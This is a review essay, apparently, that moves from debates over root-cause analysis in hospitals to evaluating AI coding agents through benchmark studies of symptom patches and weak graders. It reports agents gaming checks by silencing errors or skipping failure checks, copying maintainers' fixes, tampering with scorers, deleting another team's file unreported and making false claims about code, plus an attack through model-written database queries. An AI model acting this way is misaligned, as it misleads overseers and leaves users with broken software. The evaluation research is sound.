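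Latino is right that the critics' targets include a lot of poor work. Five whys is especially crude, and its faults don't discredit every method called root-cause analysis. But if only good investigations count as root-cause analyses, no bad result can count against the method. Latino also agrees that many people stop at blaming operators and still call it root-cause analysis. A hospital deciding whether to keep the method needs to know how its own staff are likely to use it.

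Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, makes a more philosophical defence, which concerns the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model. In this model, an organisation has several barriers against an accident, each with holes like a slice of cheese, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes come from mistakes by front-line staff, and others from management decisions that may be years old. Leveson has compared the model to a row of dominoes, where the first to fall brings down the rest.

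Hopkins replies that the comparison confuses two meanings of "cause". A sufficient cause guarantees its effect if nothing else changes, as with the first domino. The accident would not have happened without a necessary cause. Each hole in the Swiss cheese model is necessary but not sufficient, because the next barrier would normally have stopped the accident. The model therefore allows for many causes, including organisational ones, and doesn't treat human error as the end of the explanation.

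The same distinction answers one of Dekker's arguments. He doubts the value of looking back for causes because nobody can know enough about a complex organisation to predict what it will do. Hopkins responds that prevention doesn't require such predictions, and that it's enough to find and change conditions that would have prevented the accident had they been different. Critics also warn that hindsight makes past mistakes look more obvious than they were. Hopkins agrees that this is a serious problem when assigning blame, but thinks hindsight is useful for prevention because it shows investigators things that the people involved could not have known.

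Hopkins makes the stronger argument about dominoes, but he also says that any accident has an infinite number of necessary causes. For instance, an injured worker would have been safe at home, but nobody learns much from that. He proposes concentrating on causes that someone can control, which is close to one of the stopping rules on Leveson's list. The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests, since both accept that investigators select causes for practical reasons. Hopkins regards this as sensible, while Leveson worries about what the selection leaves out.

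A third reply is that the critics have not shown that their alternatives work. *The Emperor has no clothes* (Cooper, 2020) reviews the "New View", a group of approaches that includes Dekker's "Safety Differently" and Hollnagel's "Safety-II". Safety-II encourages organisations to study how work usually goes right as well as why it sometimes goes wrong. Cooper found no peer-reviewed evidence that any of these approaches reduced injuries, and argues that they offer no practical methods of their own. He says they have nevertheless influenced safety regulators in Australia, Britain, the Netherlands and New Zealand.

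Cooper's paper is a position paper, and its criticism applies more to Dekker and Hollnagel than to Leveson, who also finds Safety-II too vague to use. Leveson points out that a chemical plant can meet its production quota, which is something going right, while polluting its surroundings. Cooper's challenge doesn't support the idea of a single root cause, because Card's example shows, without a clinical trial, that one incident can have several accurate explanations. But the challenge does matter to anyone who hopes to reduce accidents by replacing one method of investigation with another.

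### What hospitals got from their analyses

The evidence on root-cause analysis in hospitals is mostly discouraging. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) reviewed all 302 analyses that a large teaching hospital in New York State carried out between 2001 and 2008. Teams of six to eight people usually held one or two meetings and agreed on a report. They proposed solutions in only 106 cases.

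The most common proposals were training (20%), a change of process (19.6%) and reminders of an existing policy (15.2%). The paper's abstract gives 731 solutions, but its results section gives 499, or 4.7 per analysis. The second total fits the 106 cases, so the first may be a mistake. In one case, surgeons had left a sponge inside a patient. The team analysing the case concluded that the hospital's policy for counting sponges was effective "despite this occurrence", blamed human error and proposed re-emphasising the policy at staff meetings.

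Safety engineers usually consider such measures weak because they leave the hazard in place and depend on people to avoid it. Few of the proposals would have removed a hazard through better design. Several types of incident recurred during the eight years, including objects left in patients, medication errors and surgery on the wrong part of the body. Kellogg and colleagues think the weak solutions contributed to this.

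This is plausible, but the study doesn't establish it. The hospital performed about 35,000 operations a year, so a few sponges might have been left behind even if its repairs had made each operation much safer. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers lacked the information to examine each solution in context. Incidents of the same type may also have different causes. For example, a sponge might be left behind because of a miscount or because an X-ray missed part of the abdomen.

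Peerally and colleagues describe an error that recurred after an investigation. A surgeon implanted the wrong lens during a routine cataract operation. The investigators found that the surgeon had brought one lens into the room, an assistant had brought the wrong one, and the double check had failed. The hospital wrote a protocol that made the surgeon responsible for choosing the lens, trained staff, improved its documentation and put up a poster about double checks. A year later, a different surgeon at the same hospital chose the wrong lens and implanted it in another patient. The new protocol had changed who selected the lens without making the selection reliable.

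Poor implementation may explain some recurrences. Peerally and colleagues cite estimates that hospitals carry out only 45–70% of the actions their analyses recommend. If a hospital never took the recommended action, a recurrence is little evidence of whether the analysis identified the right cause. They also note that the analysis teams are usually local staff, who may lack the training of professional accident investigators and have reasons to protect their relationships with colleagues.

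### England changes its method

England's National Health Service has tried to address some of these problems by replacing root-cause analysis with its Patient Safety Incident Response Framework. Under the framework, organisations should investigate how tasks, equipment, people and working conditions combined to produce an incident. They can also investigate fewer incidents, so that they have more time for each and for making improvements. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) reports that the NHS launched the framework in March 2020, and examines its effects at one large mental health organisation that adopted it in 2023.

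Challinor and colleagues compared seven root-cause reports, chosen at random from 28 completed between January 2022 and January 2023, with all seven systems-based reports completed between January 2024 and January 2025. They scored the quality of each report, then extracted its recommendations and sorted them by how much they relied on people to behave differently.

| | Root-cause analysis | Systems-based |
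|---|---|---|
| Reports | 7 | 7 |
| Recommendations | 57 | 136 |
| Remove or replace the hazard | 2 (4%) | 1 (1%) |
| Protect people through design | 8 (14%) | 14 (10%) |
| Rely on training, policies and similar measures | 47 (82%) | 121 (89%) |

The newer reports scored higher for quality, averaging 1.73 out of 2 compared with 1.09 for the older ones. They did especially well on involving patients and families. But the scoring tool was designed for systems-based investigations, so it favoured them. The recommendations changed much less, and with both methods the most common was to remind staff of an existing policy or standard.

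The slightly higher share of weak recommendations doesn't mean that the new method is worse. The systems-based reports contained 15 stronger recommendations, compared with 10 in the older reports. They also covered only homicides and non-accidental deaths, while the older ones included incidents such as a medication error, which may be easier to prevent through design. Seven reports from each method at one organisation are too few to separate the effect of the method from the effect of the incident type. Challinor and colleagues also didn't measure whether incidents recurred, so we don't know which method made patients safer. Their results suggest that investigators can adopt a broader theory of accidents and still recommend much the same fixes.

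One reason may be that investigators lack skill and support. *Investigating under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF)*, a 2025 report by England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body, reviewed the change using feedback from hundreds of people who had attended the body's courses, investigation reports and the body's own use of the new tools. Staff welcomed the move away from blaming individuals, but many knew of the tools but lacked the expertise to use them, and had little chance to practise in training. Some had attended courses in their own time. Under time pressure, investigators still relied on written statements instead of the interviews the framework recommended. NHS England replied in October 2025 that it was already working on training, oversight and the design of the tools.

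Latino's defence of root-cause analysis therefore also applies to its replacement. People can do a systems-based investigation badly, and early results may underestimate what it could achieve with better training.

### Judging a repair by whether failures return

The dispute suggests a way to evaluate AI agents, although none of these researchers set out to do so. Whether an agent found the root cause depends on where someone chose to stop tracing causes. An evaluator can avoid settling that choice by testing whether failures of the same class still occur.

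For example, an engineer could repair the `range()` crash caused by an enormous step at any of three points in the causal chain. To decide which repair removes the root cause, a grader has to pick one of those points. The grader can avoid that choice by checking whether enormous steps still crash the program and whether valid calls still return the right list, since the answer can be the same wherever the agent made its repair.

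This standard also avoids unfairly favouring deep repairs. Card notes that if a hospital could make it impossible to give medicine without checking a wristband, it would prevent another such error however many distant causes remained. A barcode reader that blocks the medicine until a nurse scans the patient comes close, and would probably do more to prevent a repeat than a better printer, although the printer is further back in the chain. A guard close to the failure can likewise be a good repair if it covers the whole class of failures and preserves intended behaviour.

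Someone still has to define the class, and that takes judgement too. Almost any patch will succeed if the class is "crashes on this exact input", and almost none will if it is "errors in `range()`". The barcode reader would stop medicines going to the wrong patient, but the staff shortage would still cause other kinds of harm. However, an evaluator can define the class before the agent starts work and apply the same definition to every agent. This is harder with a root cause, because people usually choose the stopping point after they know what happened.

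In software, an engineer can also test directly whether a condition is what Hopkins calls a necessary cause, by changing it and running the program again to see whether the failure disappears. Accident investigators can rarely do this. But the test doesn't show which necessary cause an agent should have repaired. For example, both patches for `range(9.9, '0')` make the crash disappear.

One drawback of judging by recurrence is that failures may seem to stop because nobody reports them. Dekker and Pitzer (2015), in *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, cite a study of Finnish construction and manufacturing from 1977 to 1991 in which lower rates of reported incidents correlated with higher rates of death (–0.82). The study shows that a falling count can be a poor guide to safety, though it doesn't prove that anyone hid incidents. Leveson describes a clearer case, in which rewarding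 groups for having the fewest accidents led them to hide minor incidents, while serious accidents increased. An agent could produce a similar result by silencing an error message, so the evaluator should count failures independently of any log or alert that the agent can change.

Agents also get no credit under this standard for understanding a failure. If two agents both stop a class of failures but only one explains why the failures happened, both pass, even though the explanation could help maintainers find a related fault elsewhere.

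The loss is most serious for rare failures. Suppose a program fails at random once in every 1,000 runs, and an agent makes a change that has no effect. The chance that the next 1,000 runs all succeed is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. An evaluator would need about 3,000 successful runs to bring the chance of accepting such a change below 5%. Even then, a change that only halved the failure rate would have a 22% chance of passing.

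Running a computer program 3,000 times may take only minutes, but for an accident that happens once every ten years on average, the same standard would require about 30 years without one. Leveson warns that people often take a period without losses as a sign that the risk has fallen, when only their perception of it has changed. They may then behave less carefully. Waiting to see whether a failure returns is also an unacceptable test if the failure could kill someone.

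An evaluator can sometimes avoid the wait by creating the conditions that trigger the failure. The call `range(9.9, '0')` may be rare in ordinary use, but it crashes the faulty version of PHP whenever someone makes it. Finding other such inputs requires some idea of why the program crashed, so causal analysis still helps in deciding what to test. When a failure depends on a rare combination of conditions that nobody has identified, more testing may never reproduce it. The evaluator then has to check whether the design still allows the failure. Hospital tubes that cannot fit the wrong connector are an example of a design that prevents it.

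## Experiments that grade one repair with weak and strong checks

Automated repair programs were producing symptom patches well before language models could write code. Researchers called a patch "overfitting" if it passed the available tests but was not a good general fix. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) cites earlier studies that found overfitting rates between 73% and 98%. *Astor* (2018) describes research which found that most patches from three early systems avoided the bug by deleting functionality.

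Evaluators can measure how often agents patch symptoms by grading the same patches twice, first with a weak check, such as the proof-of-concept input, and then with a stronger one, such as the developer's test. Patches that pass the first and fail the second are suspected symptom patches. Because both pass rates come from the same patches, the gap between them can't be due to differences in bug difficulty.

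The gap between the weak and strong checks can be expressed as a share of all patches or as a share of those that passed the weak check. If 80 of 100 patches pass the weak check and 50 of those also pass the strong one, the gap is 30 percentage points, but 37.5% of the apparent successes (30 of 80) fail the strong check. The second figure is more useful to an overseer who has just seen a patch pass the weak check.

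### 112 bugs and four checks

Le and colleagues, whose collection includes the PHP bug, ran the most detailed recent experiment of this kind. Their 112 bugs come from 84 open-source projects; 62 are in Go, 25 in C or C++, and 25 in Rust. The evaluator put each patch through the same four checks as the PHP patches, ending with the developer's test. It replayed the proof-of-concept input ten times because some crashes happen only occasionally. For the last check, it added the maintainers' new tests to the project and ran the whole suite again.

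The collection included a bug only if the project's maintainers had added or substantially changed a test along with their fix and that fix passed all four checks. A perfect score was therefore possible. These requirements also favour well-maintained projects, so the pass rates may not hold for software in general.

In the main comparison, three Claude models from Anthropic worked on the same bugs with the same tools and instructions.

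| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed regression tests | Passed developers' tests | Crash-stopping patches that failed developers' tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

Opus 4.7, the newest of the three, stopped the crash in 101 cases. An overseer using only the crash check would have accepted all 101 patches, but 33 of them failed the developers' tests.

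Le and colleagues found that, between the oldest model and the newest, the pass rate rose by 12.5 points on the crash check and by 16.9 points on developers' tests. These figures don't support their conclusion that newer models are getting better at suppressing symptoms while improving only marginally on developers' tests. The gap between the two pass rates widened from 33.9 points to 36.6 with the first upgrade, which fits their conclusion, but narrowed to 29.5 with the second. Each model had only one attempt at each bug, so changes of a few points could be chance.

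A weaker version of their conclusion holds. Opus 4.7 failed the crash check on only 11 bugs but the developers' tests on 44. A benchmark that uses only the crash check will soon have little room to show improvement, and readers may think the problem is nearly solved.

### Why regression tests revealed so little

About 95% of each model's patches passed the regression tests, because these tests already existed when the bug was in the code and had not caught it. The unpatched program would normally pass them too.

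In the Go results, all 62 of Sonnet 4.0's patches passed the regression tests, but only 43 stopped the crash.

Regression tests can expose an agent that stops a crash by removing a working feature. But a typical symptom patch changes behavior only on inputs that used to crash, and projects rarely have tests for those inputs. Adding regression tests to a replay of the crash therefore makes the check only slightly stronger. Many benchmarks use nothing stronger. Of the 13 benchmarks and datasets that Le and colleagues surveyed, three judged a patch only by the crashing input, and two added only the existing tests.

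Tests of ordinary behaviour can be more informative when a fix is likely to interfere with that behaviour. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) studied programs that let attackers do harm through text generated by a language model. Agents often blocked particular keywords in that text but left other attacks possible. On average, 72.3% of the patches passed the security tests or the functional tests but not both.

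### Crashes in the Linux kernel

*Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (Huang, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) introduced Live-kBench, a benchmark that keeps adding newly discovered crashes in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Its first release has 534 bugs, which an automated system called Syzbot found by running huge numbers of unusual inputs. Syzbot's reports typically contain a crash record and one input that triggers the crash, so they give little information about what the kernel should have done instead.

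For the weak check, the evaluator runs the crashing input 25 times on the patched kernel. For the strong check, a language model compares the agent's patch with the maintainers' fix and judges nine times whether the two are equivalent, and the majority result is used. To count as equivalent, the patches must have the same structure and logic, but variable names can differ.

Claude Opus 4.5 did best, resolving 74% of the crashes on the first attempt. About 20% of its patches were equivalent to the maintainers' fix. Google's Gemini 3 Pro resolved 70% and matched the maintainers' fix in 15% of cases.

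Huang and colleagues describe three common faults in patches that stopped the crash without matching the maintainers' fix. Some made the code return before it reached the check that had detected the problem. Others caused silent errors by changing a variable to a valid value and letting the kernel continue when the code should have reported a failure. A third group left related data or error handling inconsistent. The silent errors may do the most lasting damage, because they hide evidence of the bug.

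The crash check also rejects some working fixes. Gemini 3 Pro failed to resolve 52 of the bugs in ten attempts each. In some of these cases, the patch fixed the original bug, but the same input then triggered a separate bug already in the kernel. The evaluator recorded a failure because the kernel still crashed.

The result of even the weak check depends on how many times the evaluator runs it. For 285 of 5,340 patches by Gemini 3 Pro, the patched program handled the crashing input without failure in the first five runs, then crashed in one of the next 20. An evaluator who had stopped after five runs would have counted all 285 as successes.

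### Help that mainly stops crashes

Both groups also tested whether extra help improved the patches. Information about the weak check often helped agents pass that check but had much less effect on the stronger one. If agents were limited mainly by their understanding of the bug, this information should have helped little.

Le and colleagues first varied whether Sonnet 4.0 received instructions for building and testing each project. In C and C++, where projects use many different build systems, the instructions raised the number of crashes it stopped from 18 to 23 out of 25, and the number of patches that passed the developers' tests from 7 to 9. The instructions made little difference in Go and Rust, where a few standard commands work for most projects.

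They then varied whether the agent could see the proof-of-concept input. For Go, this was a short, readable program that showed which function failed and how to call it. With it, the agent stopped 59 of 62 crashes instead of 43, while the number of patches that passed the developers' tests rose from 26 to 30. For C and C++, the input was a file, often unreadable to a person, that was fed directly to the program. Supplying it changed neither figure. The bug reports for those projects already included a trace of where the crash occurred.

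In the Linux experiments, Huang and colleagues gave the agent a tool for running its patched kernel and checking whether the crash still happened. Gemini 3 Pro used the tool just under twice per bug on average. Its crash resolution rate rose from 58.1% to 75.0%, but the share of patches equivalent to the maintainers' fix barely changed, from 15.0% to 15.3%.

Across 534 bugs, that is about 90 more resolved crashes and one more equivalent patch. If the extra patches had matched the maintainers' fixes as often as the others, there would have been about 23 more equivalent patches. Huang and colleagues attribute part of the increase in resolved crashes to suppression, since the tool rewards any change that stops the crash. This is likely, but the extra bugs may also have been harder and had more possible fixes, in which case even good patches would match less often.

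These results make it difficult to compare benchmarks that give agents different amounts of help. A developer could raise an agent's score on the crash check by 17 points just by letting it run that check itself, and customers might see almost no improvement in the repairs.

### Patches that SWE-bench wrongly passed

A developer's test is a stronger check than a crash replay, but it can still be too weak. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of real problems from Python projects, grades patches with tests that the maintainers wrote. Two studies from 2025 looked for wrong patches that had passed these tests. The studies used agents that are now well out of date, so the rates they found are mainly of historical interest.

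In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write additional tests and looked for cases where an agent's patch and the maintainers' patch behaved differently. Two of the researchers then reviewed each discrepancy. They identified 345 wrong patches that SWE-bench had counted as correct.

One example came from a task in the plotting library seaborn, which needed to fit a curve to data with missing values. In the original test, each incomplete row lacked both x and y values. The agent's patch removed missing values from the x and y lists separately, which worked because the lists stayed the same length. When only an x value was missing, the lengths differed and the program raised an error. The maintainers' patch removed any row that lacked either value.

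Some of the 345 passed because of faults in the program that read SWE-bench's test results, rather than because of weak tests. For example, the program could misread a test's name when the output ran over two lines, so some failures went uncounted. In the tasks where the researchers found the tests inadequate, the new tests rejected 28.4% of passing patches in one version of SWE-bench and 15.7% in another. Those tasks were only 23 of the 300 in the first version and 26 of the 500 in the second, so the rates do not apply to the benchmark as a whole.

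Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined patches from three agents on the 500-task version of SWE-bench. The benchmark had run only the test files that the maintainers changed in their fix. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, they found that 7.8% of the passing patches were wrong. They then compared the agents' patches with the maintainers' fixes, using generated tests designed to pass with one and fail with the other, and found that 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently.

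In one case, the mathematics library SymPy rejected ordinary points on a plane because it wrongly concluded that they had imaginary coordinates, but only when the user had switched off automatic evaluation. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever that setting was off, so SymPy then accepted points whose coordinates really were imaginary. The maintainers corrected the check itself. The agent's patch was clearly a symptom patch, but it had passed the tests that the maintainers wrote for the issue.

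### When a different patch is still valid

Wang, Pradel and Liu inspected 77 of the patches that behaved differently from the maintainers' fix. They judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be correct, and could not decide about the other 51. Half of the wrong patches broke something else, and six fixed only part of the problem. *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (2018) identified the same two faults in patches from older repair programs.

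The estimated error rate depends heavily on the 51 undecided cases. About 29% of the inspected patches would be wrong if all 51 were correct, and about 95% if none were. Applying this range to the 29.6% of passing patches that behaved differently gives an error rate of 8% to 28% among all passing patches. Wang, Pradel and Liu estimate 11%. More testing would not settle many of these cases, because the original issue often didn't specify what the program should do.

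Developers' tests partly fill this gap by showing what the maintainers wanted, but they also enforce preferences unrelated to a bug's cause. Le and colleagues note that a developer's test may check coding conventions or the intended design, and that some tests are too narrow. A patch could completely remove a bug's cause and still fail because its error message is worded differently. Some of Opus 4.7's 33 suspected symptom patches may therefore be good repairs. Some of the 68 patches that passed may also have faults that the tests don't cover.

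Sometimes the user needs the agent to respect the preference, as with PHP's rules for `range()`. But if an agent had no way to learn of a preference, failing to satisfy it is weak evidence that the agent misunderstood the bug.

The rule in the Linux study is even stricter, because the judge would reject an equally good fix that was structured differently from the one the maintainers chose. Huang and colleagues therefore treat the equivalence rate as a lower bound on the share of valid patches and the crash resolution rate as an upper bound. For Claude Opus 4.5, that share is between 20% and 74%. The study gives good reason to doubt that 74% of the patches were valid, but it can't establish whether most of them were.

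The language model that judged equivalence was probably not the main source of error, since its verdicts matched human reviewers' on 71 of 79 patches from an earlier study. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *PATCHEVAL*, are more critical of such judges. They found that language model judges could miss syntax errors and be misled by superficial similarity. But they wanted a judge to decide whether a patch was correct, which is harder than deciding whether two patches have the same logic. They ran security and functionality tests instead, because a patch can be correct without resembling the maintainers' fix, or resemble it and still leave the vulnerability open. According to these tests, the best system repaired 53 of 230 vulnerabilities.

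### Errors that widen or narrow the gap

The gap also depends on whether the evaluator applied the strong check properly. In Le and colleagues' trials, an agent correctly fixed a bug in the web framework Fiber and then improved one of the project's tests. The maintainers had changed the same test file, and the evaluation program could not merge the two sets of changes, so it recorded a failure without running the maintainers' test. Such conflicts affected up to about 32% of cases in a complete run. Le and colleagues solved the problem by restoring the original test files before adding the maintainers' versions. Without that step, the gap would have included many patches that failed only because the agent had written tests.

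Other errors make agents look better than they are. One agent with web access looked up a bug in a Go compression library, downloaded the maintainers' fix and followed it. Another found the answer in the project's change history, where a human developer would reasonably look. Both patches passed the developers' tests, so they would count as resolutions even though they don't show whether the agent could have found the cause itself. For this reason, *Vul4Py* (2026), a benchmark that compares an exploit test with functional tests in Python, forbids agents from reading the change history. It also forbids them from altering tests.

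An agent may also reproduce a fix from its training data. Gemini 3 Pro matched the maintainers' patch for 16.7% of the Linux bugs fixed before its training cutoff and 13.6% of those fixed after it. The two groups of bugs were broadly similar, so memory may explain part of the difference. If so, an agent can pass even the strictest check by recall, and bugs fixed after the cutoff are a fairer test.

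Evaluators can have a language model write stronger tests, but those tests may be wrong. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), 65 of 105 such tests failed on the developers' fix. A test that fails on that fix is more likely to be mistaken than to have found a hidden bug. Evaluators can filter out these tests by first running every new test on the developers' fix, although a test that passes may still require details that a good alternative patch would lack.

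### Newer models and cheating rates

Neither the 112-bug study nor the Linux study includes models released in November 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Newer models may do better, since the gap was narrower for Opus 4.7, but one improvement between two models does not establish a trend.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI safety firm, does cover these newer models. It reports that, on average across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated on ordinary tasks in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the older Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%.

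These figures measure cheating rather than symptom-patching. According to Faisal, Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, crosses a boundary it should respect or reaches its goal in a way that undermines that goal. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a file another team was still using and did not report it. An agent that disabled a feature to stop it crashing might also count as cheating. But an agent that honestly misreads bugs could have a cheating rate of zero and still fix none of their causes.

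## Experiments that test whether the agent understood the problem

When a patch fails a developer's test, the result doesn't show why. The agent may have misread the bug, or it may have understood the bug and written bad code. To distinguish the two, an evaluator has to grade something besides the patch. Researchers have tried grading whether agents accept a false bug report, which code they identify as the cause, and how they explain the failure.

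### Bug reports about code that already works

Maintainers often receive reports of bugs that somebody has already fixed. An agent that gets one should confirm that the program works and leave the code alone. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this with FixedBench, a set of 200 tasks from SWE-bench. They applied the maintainers' fix to each project, then gave the agent the original bug report. An agent passed if it changed no executable code, though it could add tests or edit documentation.

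The five models tested made needless changes in 35% to 65% of the tasks. They included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, which both have successors, so current rates may be lower. The conditions favoured the agents, because each program was ready to run and the last entry in its change history was the fix. When the researchers deleted the history and made the agents set up the program themselves, Sonnet 4.6's needless edits rose from 35% of tasks to 50%. Providing a ready-made test showing that the bug was gone lowered the rate only to about 27%. More reasoning hardly helped GPT-5.4 mini, which left the code alone in 61.5% of tasks at its lowest reasoning setting and 65.8% at its highest, a difference small enough to be chance.

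Gloaguen and colleagues then had another model classify what Sonnet 4.6 did in each run.

| Action by Sonnet 4.6 | Runs that left the code alone | Runs with needless edits |
|---|---|---|
| Checked the change history | 63.8% | 31.4% |
| Tried to reproduce the bug before editing | 49.2% | 30.0% |
| Acknowledged that the bug was already fixed | 90.8% | 25.7% |

Sonnet 4.6 made needless edits in 70 of the 200 runs. In about 18 of the 70, it acknowledged that the bug was already fixed and still changed the code. In the other 52 or so, it never acknowledged the fix, so failing to notice it was the more common problem. The counts are approximate because the model that classified the runs missed about a quarter of the behaviours that human reviewers found in a sample of 50.

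### Why checking first has a cost

The researchers also varied the instructions. The table shows how often each model correctly left the code alone.

| Instruction added to the bug report | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it, or change nothing if it is absent | 80.5% | 88.5% |

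Telling the agent to reproduce the bug did not help by itself. With that instruction, Sonnet 4.6 acknowledged in 79.5% of runs that the bug was gone, but left the code alone in only 65.5%, so it knowingly made needless edits in at least 14% of runs. When the instruction also allowed it to change nothing, it acknowledged the fix about as often (81.0%) and almost always left the code alone when it did. The added permission seems to have changed what the agent counted as success. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that training is responsible, because the tasks developers train models on nearly always require a change. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

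The instruction that worked best, which permitted the agent to change nothing, also made both models more likely to leave an incorrect patch as it was. For 150 tasks, the researchers had a weaker model write a patch that failed the maintainers' tests, and applied it before the agent started, so the code still needed work. With no added instruction, Sonnet 4.6 changed nothing in 70.7% of these tasks and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. With permission to change nothing, the figures rose to 81.3% and 93.6%.

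Both models therefore left badly patched code alone at least as often as correct code, with or without the instruction. The two sets of tasks differ, since the 150 include only bugs that the weaker model had failed to fix. But the instruction seems to have made the agents more cautious without making them better at telling a good earlier patch from a bad one. On unpatched code, they solved about as many tasks with the instruction as without it.

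A symptom patch would explain this pattern. If the weaker model's patch stopped the example in the bug report from failing, an agent that reran the example would see nothing wrong and conclude that its work was done. Sonnet 4.6 solved 8.7% of the 150 tasks when it started with the wrong patch in place, compared with 27.3% when it started from the original code.

### Finding the responsible code

*FaultLoc* tests only whether agents can name the code responsible for a vulnerability, so an agent can't earn credit by adding a guard where the program crashed. Each agent gets a bug report and a proof-of-concept input for one of 900 real vulnerabilities in open-source projects, and the evaluator compares its answer with the developers' patch. Even the leading agents' answers overlapped with only about 40% of the lines that developers identified as faulty, and the agents often named the wrong file.

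These scores probably understate how often the agents were right, because a bug can have several sound repairs and the developers' patch shows only one. This is less likely to explain cases where an agent named the wrong file, although some bugs have sound repairs in more than one file.

An agent can also look at the right code and then work somewhere else. Wang and colleagues ran an earlier repair agent, PatchAgent, ten times on each bug in a collection and picked out the 24 bugs it never fixed. They treated the location of the developers' patch as the correct one.

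| What PatchAgent did | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Never found or examined the correct location | 9 |
| Examined the correct line, then edited elsewhere | 9 |
| Stayed on the correct line, but its patches didn't compile or didn't stop the crash | 6 |

PatchAgent, for example, identified the right place to fix a memory error in the spell checker Hunspell, but then patched a nearby one. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the unrelated files and long chains of function calls that the agent accumulates as it works, which draw it away from the fault. Their own agent, Kumushi, starts with a ranked list of the 20 most relevant functions. Its patches passed the automated checks for 85% of 178 bugs, compared with 72% for PatchAgent. That fits their explanation, although the two agents differ in other ways.

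The 24 bugs can't show how common this drift is, because the researchers chose bugs that PatchAgent always failed to fix. Calling it "drift" may also overstate what the agent understood, since an agent reads many lines during a run and can read the faulty one without recognising the fault.

*SWEeper-Bench* (2026) measures diagnosis separately from repair. Its agents have to find bugs by using a program as a customer would, then repair them. Across 14 agents, 75.4% of runs reached the feature that contained the bug, 43.8% identified the cause and 41.0% passed the test for the repair. About 94% of the runs that identified the cause also repaired it, which suggests that diagnosis was much harder than repair. However, a language model judged from each run's record whether the agent had identified the cause, and it may have been more likely to conclude that the agent had done so if the record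 included a successful patch.

### The right place and the wrong explanation

An agent reviewing code for security flaws can name the right file but misidentify the flaw. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 265 real code changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into programs such as Firefox. An agent earned credit only if it explained what would trigger the failure, which operation would become unsafe and which security condition this would break. The best of eight models, Grok 4.6, did so for 78.1% of the vulnerabilities. In 68% of all misses, the agent reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but described a different mechanism.

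One of these changes, in the data transfer tool curl, left part of the program pointing at memory that could already have been released. All eight agents reported a problem in the right file, but four thought the program would never release the memory, which is nearly the opposite mistake. A repair based on that diagnosis would add code to release the memory and leave the real fault in place.

Yang and colleagues also showed the agents a repaired version of each change. A grader that checked only whether a report named the right file would have credited about three-quarters of the reviews of the repaired versions with finding a vulnerability that was no longer there. The faulty file was unusually easy to locate in this experiment because the code change nearly always included it. The agents in *FaultLoc* had to search a whole project, so a correct location there is better evidence of understanding,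 although it still doesn't explain the fault.

Explanations are hard to grade because no program can run them to check whether they work. Yang and colleagues graded them with a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, which was also one of the eight models they tested. A second model agreed with 96.9% of its verdicts, but both models could make the same mistake.

A mistaken explanation can also look convincing to a person. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) examined false statements that coding agents made while working. Only 11.3% of these referred to a wrong or nonexistent part of the code. Most of the others named real functions and files but were wrong about how that code behaved, so a reviewer who checked only the names would miss the error. In two-thirds of the errors about what the task required, the agent applied a requirement to more or fewer cases than intended.

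### Filtering words instead of controlling actions

*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* provides the clearest measured case of misframing. It tested 20 combinations of agent and model on 41 program vulnerabilities that let attackers do harm through a language model's output.

One vulnerability was in LlamaIndex, a library that connects language models to other data. A user asks a question, the model writes a database query to answer it, and the program runs the query. An attacker could get the model to write a query containing the command `ATTACH DATABASE`, which can create files on the computer. The agent's patch blocked any query containing a dangerous word, which also blocked harmless queries, such as those using "attach" as a name. The maintainers' patch instead uses a database feature that approves or refuses each action a query would take. It prevents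 queries from attaching a database but still lets ordinary queries read data, whatever words they contain.

The agent treated dangerous words in the text as the problem, but the actual problem was that the database would carry out any action the text specified. Changing the word list would not have corrected this, because adding words would have blocked more harmless queries and removing words would have let more attacks through.

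The other detailed example is ChuanhuChatGPT, a chat program that displayed web code from the model without making it safe, so an attacker could run a script in a user's browser. The agent made the code safe on the usual route for messages, which stopped three versions of the attack. Messages that already had a certain wrapper skipped that step, so one attack still worked. The maintainers instead made the code safe at the point of display, which every message passes through.

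On average, the agents repaired 25.8% of the 41 vulnerabilities that depended on a model's output, compared with 36.6% of 75 others that didn't, from the same kind of software. The best combination, the OpenHands agent with GPT-5.2-Codex, repaired 15 of 20 vulnerabilities in which the program ran code that its own model had written. The dangerous call is usually easy to see in these cases. The combination repaired only 5 of 18 in which the program's model wrote database queries, chose actions or produced content for display.

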